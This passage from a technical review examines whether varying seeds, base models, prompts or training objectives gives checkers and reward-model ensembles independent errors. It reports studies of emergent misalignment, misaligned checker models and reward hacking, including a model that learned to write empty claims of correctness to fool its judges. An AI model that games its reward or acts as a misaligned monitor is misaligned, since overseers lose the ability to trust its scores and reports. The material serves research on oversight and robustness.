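| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

The other seven models showed no significant effect with either seed. The last three models in the table moved in the same direction with both seeds, although Schreiber and Goldstein count them as inconsistent. A run that falls short of significance may still have a milder form of the flaw, so the seed may matter less than their classification suggests. An operator who deployed both Llama runs would probably have one misaligned checker and one somewhat misaligned checker.

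The seed also affected when the problem appeared. In the 40-step training runs of Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. Between those steps, one run could have served as a check on the other, but both were misaligned by the end of training.

### Different data, the same misalignment

Even runs on different data can acquire the same flaw. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on insecure code, bad medical advice and extreme sports. They averaged a model's internal activations over its misaligned answers and subtracted the average over its aligned answers, which gave a vector pointing from aligned to misaligned behaviour. Vectors from differently trained models had a cosine similarity above 0.8. Identical directions score 1, and random vectors typically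 score within a few hundredths of zero at the length used in a 14-billion-parameter model they studied (5,120 entries). Removing one such vector from the activations re-aligned models trained on different datasets.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, traced this flaw to the base model. Three versions of one 14-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice, shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for random adapters. Nadaf found a small set of related directions already in the base model. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions left the rate at 27.5%. The block also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so it may have removed more than the misalignment.

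The outward behaviour was similar too. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on the same three subjects gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. In a test using 50 fixed pairs of answers, fine-tuning had made two of the models favour the misaligned answer in all 50 pairs and the third in 49. The answers in these pairs all came from the medical model, which may exaggerate the similarity.

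None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the seed. But if training on three different datasets produces the same flaw, reshuffling one dataset seems unlikely to avoid it.

Training could in principle teach a model to give bad medical advice without making it misbehave in other ways. Soligo and colleagues achieved this only when they penalised changes in the model's behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, training favours general misalignment, which reduces the training loss more for a given change in the weights and is less sensitive to disturbance. As with the classifier with unequal features, a good solution exists but gradient descent doesn't reach it.

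In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried 29 schedules for varying the learning rate during training, looking for a run that matched the others' training loss but was better aligned on unrelated questions. They found none. They tested only one model and one subject, so better solutions may still exist elsewhere.

The starting model also seems to influence which questions a fine-tuned model answers badly. Zhang and colleagues could predict a fine-tuned model's alignment scores on particular questions from the original model's activations on those questions. Nadaf calculated how the first step of training would change the model's preference for a misaligned answer to each prompt. The calculated changes correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual changes after training. Much of that correlation reflects how easily each prompt's answers shift under any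 fine-tuning. This is still a problem for operators, because runs that inherit the same weak points are likely to fail on many of the same inputs.

Developers can choose fine-tuning data to move models in different directions, but they can't control the direction by changing the random seed. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat trained one version of GPT-4.1 on left-leaning answers about economics and another on right-leaning answers. The two versions moved in opposite directions on unrelated topics such as criminal justice and the environment.

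### Biases that come from the base model

The best direct comparison of the effects of seed, fine-tuning data and base model is a study of cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, using three seeds per combination. They then scored every resulting model on 32 biases.

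Some biases varied considerably with the seed, from close to zero in one run to much higher in another. But the models' overall patterns of bias depended more on the base model than on the data. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. Grouping the models by base model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by data and 0.014 for random groups. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same order.

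Models with the same base were on average only about 11% closer together than models with different bases, and models with the same data were about 4% closer. Models with the same base therefore still vary a good deal, partly because of the seed. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so "pretraining" in the paper's title covers more than the pretraining text.

OLMo and T5 differ in almost everything, while D'Amour and colleagues' BERT base models differed only in pretraining seed. This may explain why fine-tuning runs on one base model produced so much of the variance in BERT's gender associations, 70 to 75% by an estimate from their figures. Replacing the base model may add a lot of variety when the replacement comes from a different training recipe and much less when it is another run of the same one.

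### What a prompt can call up

A prompt can greatly change which behaviours a model shows without changing its weights. Nadaf had a model read the same response twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious. The model's activations differed between the two readings, and in a similar way across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf added this difference directly to the original model's activations, the share of misaligned answers rose from zero to as much as 45.4%. The weights of an apparently well-behaved model therefore already contained a reckless character, which a small change to the activations could bring out.

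A persona is a prompt that assigns the model a role. A model prompted to act as a suspicious auditor may detect things that it misses as a helpful assistant.

But prompts do not change every behavior. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the original models could read and answer Greek questions, yet none of 1,000 reasoning traces was in Greek, and no plain instruction that the researchers tried changed this. Fine-tuning raised the share of Greek traces to about 98%. One fine-tuned version then never reasoned in English on the 1,000 questions where the prompt told it to. The researchers did not try putting worked examples in the prompt, which might have done better.

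Good behaviour under one prompt is also weak evidence about the weights. Schreiber and Goldstein stopped training Qwen3-235B before its misalignment showed up on their ordinary test. Under adversarial prompts, the early version behaved much like the fully trained one. By contrast, DeepSeek-V3.1, stopped early in the same way, behaved about as well as the version trained on secure code. An operator who tests a checker only under its intended persona could miss this difference.

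The usefulness of several prompts on one model as a group of checkers depends on whether they share more errors than several models do. Hossain and colleagues made ten judges from five models, with two prompts each, but their published average doesn't answer this question. The average error correlation of 0.21 covers all 45 possible pairs of judges, and only 5 of those pairs were one model under two prompts. If the errors in those five pairs were perfectly correlated, the average for the other 40 would be 0.11, and if they were uncorrelated, it would be 0.24. The published average is therefore compatible with a second prompt adding almost no diversity or as much as a new model.

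A direct test would give the same bad inputs to one model under five prompts and to five models under one prompt, then compare the joint miss rates. It would also need to rerun one prompt several times, because some of the apparent benefit of a new persona could come from asking again. Fraser and colleagues got noticeably different harmfulness scores from repeated tests of a single model because its answers were partly random.

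### Ten personas with one blind spot

Suppose an operator creates ten checkers by giving one model ten personas, including a security auditor, a cautious lawyer and a hostile critic. The model has wrongly learned that a certain command in an obscure backup tool lists old backups, when the command actually deletes them.

Let f(p, x) be the chance that the model flags script x under persona p. Let x be a script that contains this command, and let x′ be an otherwise identical script with a command that really does list backups. If nothing in the weights distinguishes the two commands, then

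f(p, x) = f(p, x′) for every persona p

No way of combining the ten verdicts can then separate the scripts. Suppose each persona flags 10% of such scripts, dangerous or harmless, independently of the others, and any flag raises the alarm. The alarm then sounds for 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of the scripts that delete backups, and for the same share of the harmless ones. The operator gets more alarms but is no better at telling which scripts are dangerous. A test that used only dangerous scripts would miss this and make the personas look effective. A different model that knows the command might flag nearly all of the dangerous scripts and few of the harmless ones.

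A different prompt could help when the model knows what a dangerous command does but doesn't use that knowledge while skimming a long script. Asking it to explain each line before giving a verdict could expose the danger. If the model misses 10% of bad inputs, 6% through inattention and 4% through lack of knowledge, better prompts could cut the miss rate to 4% at best.

The operator can estimate how many of a model's misses come from missing knowledge and how many from knowledge the prompt didn't draw out. To do this, the operator pairs each bad input the model missed with a harmless look-alike and asks about both under many prompts. If some prompt makes the model flag the bad input more often than the look-alike, the model has the relevant knowledge. If no prompt does, the operator can still put the missing fact in the prompt, for instance by including the backup tool's manual. The manual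 adds information that isn't in the weights, so a single persona with it would do better on these scripts than all ten without it.

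## Reward-model ensembles: seed diversity under optimization pressure

The experiments so far mostly used fixed test sets, which reveal a shared error only if they happen to include an input that triggers it. Training a language model to score well with an ensemble of reward models is a harder test, because the training amounts to a search for errors the reward models share.

A reward model gives an answer a number, which should be higher for answers that people like more. Developers usually make one from a language model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number, then fine-tuning it on pairs of answers that people have compared. The usual training objective, the Bradley–Terry model, treats the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B on prompt x as

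P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here r is the score. A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 points to 95%.

Developers then train another language model to write answers that score well. Each score is the answer's true quality plus an error. Among a hundred equally good answers, the one with the highest score is the one the reward model overrates most. Training repeats this kind of selection many thousands of times, so the language model can drift towards answers that score well but are bad. Researchers call this reward hacking, or overoptimization when the score keeps rising while the quality falls. It can happen without the language model intending it. An attacker who designs inputs to exploit these errors could search more efficiently than training does, so reward models that fail during training are unlikely to do better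 against an attacker.

### Twenty-five reward models from one recipe

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran the fullest test of seeds under optimization pressure. They pretrained Google's T5 language model with five seeds at each of three sizes. The seed set the starting weights and the sample of text that each run saw. They then fine-tuned every base model with five more seeds on each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Two tasks used human preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between answers from an AI assistant. The third task was to judge whether a summary of a news article is faithful to the article.

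On held-out data, the 25 models for each task and size were almost equally accurate. At 3 billion parameters, accuracy averaged 71.4% on the Reddit summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on the assistant answers (standard deviation 0.6 points).

The reward models made very different choices in best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The table shows how often two reward models picked the same answer out of 16. Two random picks would match about 6% of the time.

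| Reward model size | Reddit, same base model | Reddit, different pretraining seeds | Assistant, same base model | Assistant, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 70% | 45% | 62% | 41% |
| 770 million | 65% | 39% | 58% | 41% |
| 3 billion | 57% | 40% | 55% | 44% |

Models from different pretraining seeds picked different answers out of 16 more than half the time at every size. Larger models showed little sign of being more alike than smaller ones, unlike the Pythia models in Fehlauer and colleagues' comparison, and fine-tuning seeds made more difference in the larger models. But many of the 16 answers may have been about equally good, so a different pick doesn't necessarily correct an error.

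A more informative measure is the share of an apparent improvement that also appears in a second model's scores. For the 3-billion-parameter models on Reddit summaries, the average score of the chosen summary, as rated by the model that chose it, rose from 0.67 with one candidate to 2.88 with 64. The published averages imply that 89% of that gain also appeared in the scores of models with the same base, but only 76% in the scores of models from other pretraining seeds. A developer who held back one fine-tuning run as an independent check would therefore see less than half of the overstatement that a separate pretraining run would reveal. Neither check would reveal an error that all 25 models make.

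With only two candidates, reward models with other pretraining seeds still confirm about 76% of the gain. More candidates increase the overstatement from 0.15 to 0.53 points, but not as a proportion of the gain.

Best-of-n can only pick from what the language model already writes. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so it can reach answers that the original would almost never have produced. To limit this, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

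objective = average reward − λ × KL(trained model ‖ original model)

λ sets the strength of the KL penalty, and KL is the divergence Fehlauer and colleagues used to compare runs. As training went on, the reward models agreed less about how to rank the new answers, especially when λ was small. Models from different pretraining seeds agreed least.

### Combining the scores

Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models and tried several ways of combining the five scores into one. They first had to make the scores comparable across models. The Bradley–Terry objective depends only on differences between scores, so one model could add 10 to every score for a prompt without changing its training loss. The median or minimum across models would then be meaningless. To prevent this, they added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

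Suppose five reward models score a sound answer at 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. They score a bad answer at 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 3.0, where the 3.0 comes from a model that greatly overrates it.

| Rule | Sound answer | Bad answer, one model fooled | Bad answer, all five give 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.24 | 3.00 |
| Median | 1.00 | 0.80 | 3.00 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.94 | 0.36 | 3.00 |
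| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.70 | 3.00 |

Under the mean, a single reward model that overrates a response can decide the outcome. The other rules prevent this, but they don't help when all five models overrate the response.

In the experiments, the rules differed little in performance, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. This suggests that a single wildly wrong member was seldom the main problem. The table below shows results for the mean. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a still larger T5 reward model scored the chosen answer above one taken from the language model without selection.

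| Task and reward model size | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, best of 64, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit, best of 64, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit, best of 64, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant, best of 32, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant, best of 32, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
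| Assistant, best of 32, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Both kinds of ensemble beat a single model in every row, and the pretraining ensemble always did best. At the largest size, the ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds achieved 43% of the pretraining ensemble's improvement on Reddit summaries and 70% on assistant answers, with far less training. A larger single model is an alternative to an ensemble. On Reddit summaries, one 3-billion-parameter model did about as well as a pretraining ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models, which has more parameters in total. On assistant answers, the ensemble did slightly better.

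The ensembles differed more clearly under reinforcement learning. The next table shows the larger reward model's average score for the trained assistant as the penalty weakens.

| λ | Single, 220 million | Fine-tuning ensemble, 220 million | Pretraining ensemble, 220 million | Single, 3 billion | Fine-tuning ensemble, 3 billion | Pretraining ensemble, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.59 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
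| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.02 | 2.15 | 2.20 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 2.32 | 2.48 | 2.55 |
| 0.01 | not run | not run | not run | 2.25 | 2.56 | 2.65 |

With small reward models, quality collapses once the penalty is weak enough. The pretraining ensemble delays and softens the collapse, while the fine-tuning ensemble does little better than a single model. At 3 billion parameters, only the single model had started to decline at the weakest penalty tested.

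These scores are probably too high for all the systems, because the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data and may make the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a separate language model that had not seen that data, to compare the answers. Ensembles did better in this comparison too, but it also showed more cases in which further optimization made the answers worse. For assistant answers, it showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble in best-of-n selection.

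### The failures that no ensemble stopped

Eisenstein and colleagues then read the trained models' outputs and measured five ways they had become worse. All five occurred with pretraining ensembles as well as single reward models.

- The assistant wrote about half its answers as lists. In the preference data, about 8% of answers were lists.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long.
- The longest stretch that these summaries had in common with the original post also doubled.
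- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
- They also dropped most of their specifics, such as numbers. A summary that gives no figures can't give a wrong one.

Only some of these flaws are straightforwardly structural. People slightly preferred longer summaries and ones that copied more, so the data rewarded both traits and training exaggerated them. The factual-accuracy score didn't reward detail. But lists were about as common among rejected answers as among preferred ones, so the reward models' bias toward them must have come from something less obvious. That bias isn't limited to T5, since *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) includes lists, along with length and needless jargon, among the features that preference models tend to overvalue.

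A more cautious rule than the mean might also have kept the ensemble's list rate down, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would have. When each of the five reward models was used alone to train an assistant, only three of the assistants reached about 50% lists. The outcome would depend on whether the other two reward models scored lists lower than other responses or just favored them less strongly.

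Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failures to how ensembles behave far from their training data. The members disagree when the data leaves the answer open, but much further from the data, they can all extrapolate the same trend and agree on a wrong answer.

A simple example shows why penalising disagreement doesn't help. Let d be a summary's extra length as a fraction of the normal length, so that d = 1 means double the normal length. Suppose true quality is 0.5d − 0.25d², which peaks at d = 1 and then falls. The training data contains only small values of d, where the curve is nearly a straight line with a slope of about 0.5. Five reward models learn straight lines with slopes of 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. At four times the normal length (d = 3), the mean score is 1.5, the mean minus the standard deviation is about 1.29, and the minimum is 1.2, but true quality is −0.75. The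 models disagree more as summaries get longer, yet all three combined scores keep rising. Only a model with a negative slope could stop the rise, and nothing in the training data would lead a run to learn one.

On the news task, ensembles helped only slightly, and pretraining seeds added little over fine-tuning seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues think this is because writing less is such a simple way to score well that it works on every reward model.

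### Why two earlier studies reached different conclusions

Coste, Anwar and colleagues were much more optimistic in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), although they varied only the fine-tuning seed. They trained five small Pythia reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters, and used them to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers. Quality never declined when they ranked answers by the lowest of the five scores or by the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With reinforcement learning, the ensembles also needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced answer quality.

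The main difference is in how quality was defined. Coste and colleagues replaced human judges with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which both labelled the training pairs and graded the final answers. If the gold model overvalues lists, the experiment counts answers with lists as better, so the bias can't show up as an error. The experiment therefore leaves out bias in the preference labels, an important source of the flaws that all runs share.

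In some experiments, Coste and colleagues also flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between people. This noise has no consistent direction, and it made the five reward models disagree far more with one another, so it produced the kind of error that an ensemble can remove. The noise also explains why the choice of rule mattered so much. With noisy labels, answers chosen by the mean eventually got worse, as in the example with one fooled model. The two studies are compatible if seeds protect well against errors specific to one run but poorly against errors that come from the labels or the shared starting point.

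A year earlier, Gleave and Irving (2022) had found in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that disagreement between ensemble members only weakly indicates where the ensemble is wrong. They fine-tuned the members from one base model to compare summaries, giving each a new final layer and a different random half of the data. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. Having people label the pairs on which the members disagreed most was no better than having them label random pairs.

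Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they shared a pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several models. Later results from ensembles with separately pretrained members support this explanation. But Gleave and Irving tested disagreement between members as a warning sign of error, and never trained a language model against the ensemble. Averaging the members' scores can remove some error even when their disagreement is a poor guide to where the error is.

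The answers' distance from the training data also matters. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared two 8-billion-parameter reward models that differed only in the order of their training data. The correlation between the models' disagreement and the answers' quality was −0.05 for ordinary answers, so disagreement was useless as a warning there, but −0.70 for unusual answers. However, the researchers found the unusual answers by searching for ones that the first model scored highly and the second scored low. As they acknowledge, this search can't find answers that both models wrongly score highly.

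### Newer reward models

Since 2025, most work has varied more than the seed, and shared errors have persisted. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned to solve school maths problems without seeing the answers. Its reward was based on language models' estimates of the probability that each solution was correct. When the model graded itself, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty claims that its answer was the only logical conclusion.

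Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the judgements of four models from different families, one of which was the model in training. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still eventually collapsed, even though the averaging method was fairly cautious. They averaged the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives a single low probability a lot of weight. If three judges give 99% and the fourth gives 1%, the result is equivalent to 31%, compared with 75% for a plain average. The model in training found patterns that most of the judges accepted. If four model families share such a weakness, varying the seed within one family is unlikely to remove it.

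Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze how selection interacts with shared errors. If the judges' errors have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance v of their mean error is σ² divided by the effective number of judges, which Hossain and colleagues calculate with the same formula. Adding judges lowers v only to ρσ². When an operator picks the best of K answers, the expected error in the winner's score is at most √(2v ln K), apart from any constant bias on the prompt, provided that large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. With ρ = 0.5, this limit is the same for an unlimited number of judges choosing among K² answers as for one judge choosing among K, such as 64 answers compared with eight.

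They also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. Suppose every judge overrates confident answers by one point. The scores are the same as if confident answers really were one point better, so no calculation on the scores can distinguish the two cases.

The experiments with existing reward models were small. In one, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. In another, five reward models scored 32 attempts by a very weak model at each maths problem. Choosing the attempt with the highest mean score gave a correct one on 10% of the problems, about three percentage points more than an average single reward model. A perfect reward model would have reached about 37%. No other way of combining the scores clearly beat the mean.

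A more favourable theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that if a reward model is close enough to the true reward on the original model's answers, the gains from training against it carry over to true quality. The paper also gives a rate at which averaging reward models brings the result closer to the true reward, though averaging can't remove errors that all the models share.

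Some of that shared part comes from the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward models built on Llama favour words about achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma favour words about love and relationships. The pattern appeared in reward models from 2 to 27 billion parameters. When Christian and colleagues fine-tuned both base models on the same 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed over the first third of training and then stayed open. Training on more than about 100,000 preferences largely closed the gap between Llama and Gemma, but not the gap between either model and Qwen. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten scoring layers on one Gemma model gave substantially different scores for the same answers, but that variation doesn't necessarily affect a bias they all inherit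 from the model.

Using different base models does not reliably remove shared errors either. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) examined how a few words added at the start of a text shift a reward model's preferences. Different base models began with distinct biases, but training on the same preference data made those biases similar. Perhaps preference data overrides the base model only on matters the data covers well. If so, an ensemble needs different preference data to avoid shared errors on those matters and different base models to avoid them elsewhere. None of these newer studies compares models pretrained with the same recipe but different seeds, so the evidence that pretraining ensembles do better still comes from models of up to 3 billion parameters.

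Collecting new preferences on the answers that training produces addresses overoptimization more directly. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this repeatedly and trained a new reward model each time. Overoptimization shrank from round to round. Training each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far helped most. After four rounds a little overoptimization remained, whether they used the latest reward model or an ensemble of all of them.

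Rentschler and Roberts returned to a single judge, the model grading itself, and showed it the correct answer on 10% of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable through the long training run that had previously ended in collapse. When the judge saw correct answers on 1% of the problems, accuracy slipped only slightly, whereas adding three judges from other families had not prevented the collapse.

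## Selecting or training models to disagree

If changing the seed makes too little difference, a developer can keep the same data and architecture but train many models and keep the few that follow different rules, or add a term to the training objective that rewards models for disagreeing. The added term technically changes the training recipe, but it requires few new labels.

### Choosing among many runs

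Selection would work well in Zhao and colleagues' question task, where a few labelled sentences show which rule a run learned. It fails when no run has learned the rule the developer wants. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) made pictures out of four blocks, any one of which was enough to identify the class: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a small photograph. They trained five sets of 32 networks with different seeds, and all 160 networks relied on the digit. On pictures where only one of the other blocks was informative, they did no better than chance. Given this result, the share of runs that use another block is probably below 2%, so a developer might train hundreds more without finding one to select.

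When runs vary, selecting among them can bring a small gain. Teney and colleagues also trained 64 image classifiers on three visual styles, such as cartoons and photographs, and tested them on a fourth. The classifiers averaged 82.0%, and the best scored only 82.9%, even though the researchers used the test answers to pick it.

Selection also fails when nobody knows which inputs to probe. A broad test set may not help, because its average score can hide the inputs that matter. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined benchmarks on which models with better in-distribution accuracy are commonly found to do better out of distribution too. They found coherent groups of inputs within these benchmarks for which this pattern does not hold.

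A developer can search for inputs on which models disagree and study those. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) did this with 12 models from four companies and collected about 44,000 scenarios on which their responses differed strongly. This method can uncover differences nobody thought to look for, but it misses errors that all the models share, since they agree on those inputs.

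An ambiguous task doesn't always produce varied answers, so sometimes there is no disagreement to find. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), each coding model wrote ten programs per vaguely described task. On 50 to 73% of the tasks in one benchmark, depending on the model, all ten programs behaved identically. These programs were repeated samples from one model, not the product of new seeds.

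### Training independent heads

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, get several rules out of a single training run. Their method, DivDis, uses labelled training data plus unlabelled target data, meaning inputs like those the model will meet in use. The network has one shared body and several heads, which are small final layers that each give their own answer. Training minimises

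loss = Σᵢ CE(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y))

CE(fᵢ) is head i's ordinary loss on the labelled data, so every head has to fit the labels. The second sum covers all pairs of heads and uses only the target data:

MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = KL(p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) p(ŷⱼ))

This is the mutual information between the heads' answers. It compares how often each pair of answers occurs with how often it would occur if the heads were independent, and it is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. The last term penalizes a head for giving nearly every target input the same answer. p(y) is the expected mix of answers, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two extra terms.

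Lee and colleagues aim for independence instead of maximum disagreement because a head that reverses another's answers on the target data still relies on the same features.

To choose between the heads, DivDis ranks the target inputs by how much the heads' answers differ, has a person label the top few (16 in most of the experiments), and keeps the head that gets the most right.

The main test used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds on land or water backgrounds. In this version's training data, every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. The score is a model's accuracy on its worst of the four combinations of bird and background. An ensemble of two independently trained networks scored 34.8%. Using labels to pick the better of two such networks raised that only to 36.0%, because neither did well. DivDis, which also used labels to pick one of its two heads, reached 82.4%.

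DivDis also scored 90.4% at detecting tumours in images from an unfamiliar hospital, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabelled data. It did less well on a set of celebrity photographs in which some training examples already broke the misleading pattern. It scored 55.0% on the worst group, while an older method that gives extra weight to misclassified examples scored 81.1% when its developers could tune it on that group.

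### Training a second model to disagree with the first

D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trains whole models one after another. The first, h₁, gets ordinary training. The second, h₂, then minimises

loss = CE(h₂) + α × (average of A(x) over unlabelled out-of-distribution inputs)

A(x) = −log[p₁(yes) p₂(no) + p₁(no) p₂(yes)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to each answer. The bracketed term is the chance that they would answer differently if each sampled an answer from its own probabilities. The penalty A(x) is therefore small when they disagree confidently, and α sets the penalty's weight. Pagliardini and colleagues advise against training both models at once, which was unstable and tended to produce more complicated rules.

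Suppose every training picture is either a red circle, labelled yes, or a blue square, labelled no. The right rule is to answer yes to circles, but the first model learns the easier feature, colour, and is 99% sure of every answer. Four rules fit the labels perfectly and differ only on red squares and blue circles. The table shows how each method would score each rule if the second model learned it and was also 99% sure of every answer. Mutual information is calculated in bits, with each answer counted as a plain yes or no.

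| Second model answers yes to | Red square | Blue circle | D-BAT penalty on these two | Mutual information, all four kinds of picture equally common | Mutual information, only these two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red things | yes | no | 3.92 | 1 | 1 |
| Circles | no | yes | 0.02 | 0 | 1 |
| Anything red or round | yes | yes | 1.97 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Only red circles | no | no | 1.97 | 0.31 | 0 |

D-BAT pushes the second model towards using shape, as Pagliardini and colleagues prove for a setting like this one. DivDis also favours shape if the unlabelled pictures include all four combinations of colour and shape in equal numbers. But if they include only red squares and blue circles, the colour and shape rules always give opposite answers. Each rule's answer can then be predicted from the other's, so DivDis penalises the correct shape rule as heavily as a copy of the first model.

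Pagliardini and colleagues ran a larger version of this example with handwritten digits, giving each digit its own colour in training. They also joined digits to pictures of clothing or vehicles, so that either half identified the class. The table compares ordinary training with the better of two D-BAT models, which they chose using labelled validation pictures.

| Task | Unlabelled data like the test data | Unlabelled data from elsewhere |
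|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% to 90.2% | 27.1% to 90.1% |
| Digit joined to clothing | 52.9% to 94.8% | 52.9% to 89.0% |
| Digit joined to car or truck | 50.0% to 73.3% | 50.0% to 58.0% |
| Tumours, unfamiliar hospital | 80.3% to 93.1% | 80.3% to 88.8% |
| Household objects, unfamiliar style | 50.4% to 51.1% | 51.7% to 51.7% |

The second version of the coloured-digit test used only five digits, so its starting accuracy is higher. The gains are largest where the researchers built a misleading feature into the data. On household objects, where they built in no such feature, a second model trained to disagree was barely better than an ordinary one.

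### Penalising similar gradients

Both methods need unlabelled inputs on which the rules come apart. The method Teney and colleagues applied to their four-block pictures does without them. It compares the models' input gradients, which list how much a model's top score changes when each number in its input changes slightly. For a model that uses only colour, the gradient is zero for shape. The training loss adds a penalty on the overlap between every pair of models:

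loss = Σᵢ CE(gᵢ) + λ Σ ∇gᵢ(x) · ∇gⱼ(x)

In the colour and shape example, two colour models might both have gradients of (1, 0), with an overlap of 1. A colour model and a shape model, with gradients of (1, 0) and (0, 1), have an overlap of 0.

The next table shows the accuracy of the best model for each block when the other three blocks are random. The last row gives the accuracy of a network that could learn only from that block during training.

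| Models | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 seeds, no penalty | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 models with penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 models with penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 models with penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Only that block informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

With the penalty, different models learned different blocks, including all those that every ordinary run had ignored. A typical model was good at only one block. Getting this result may take many models. When Pagliardini and colleagues tried the penalty with two heads on pictures of paired digits, the heads either lost accuracy or learned very little about the harder digit.

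### Getting the right mix of inputs

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) confirmed that the performance of DivDis and D-BAT depends on which unlabelled inputs the developer has. They used images that joined a digit to a vehicle, and varied how often the two halves indicated the same class. D-BAT did best when the halves always conflicted, and DivDis did best when they conflicted half the time. With other mixes, a method could lose up to 30 percentage points of accuracy, and changing the penalty strength or training more models did not make up for the loss.

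A developer usually doesn't know the mix, since finding out would require knowing the right answers. Suitable inputs are also hard to make. Pagliardini and colleagues made them in a two-dimensional example by shifting training points until the models disagreed. They report that this doesn't work for deep networks on complex inputs, because a tiny, meaningless change is usually enough to cause disagreement.

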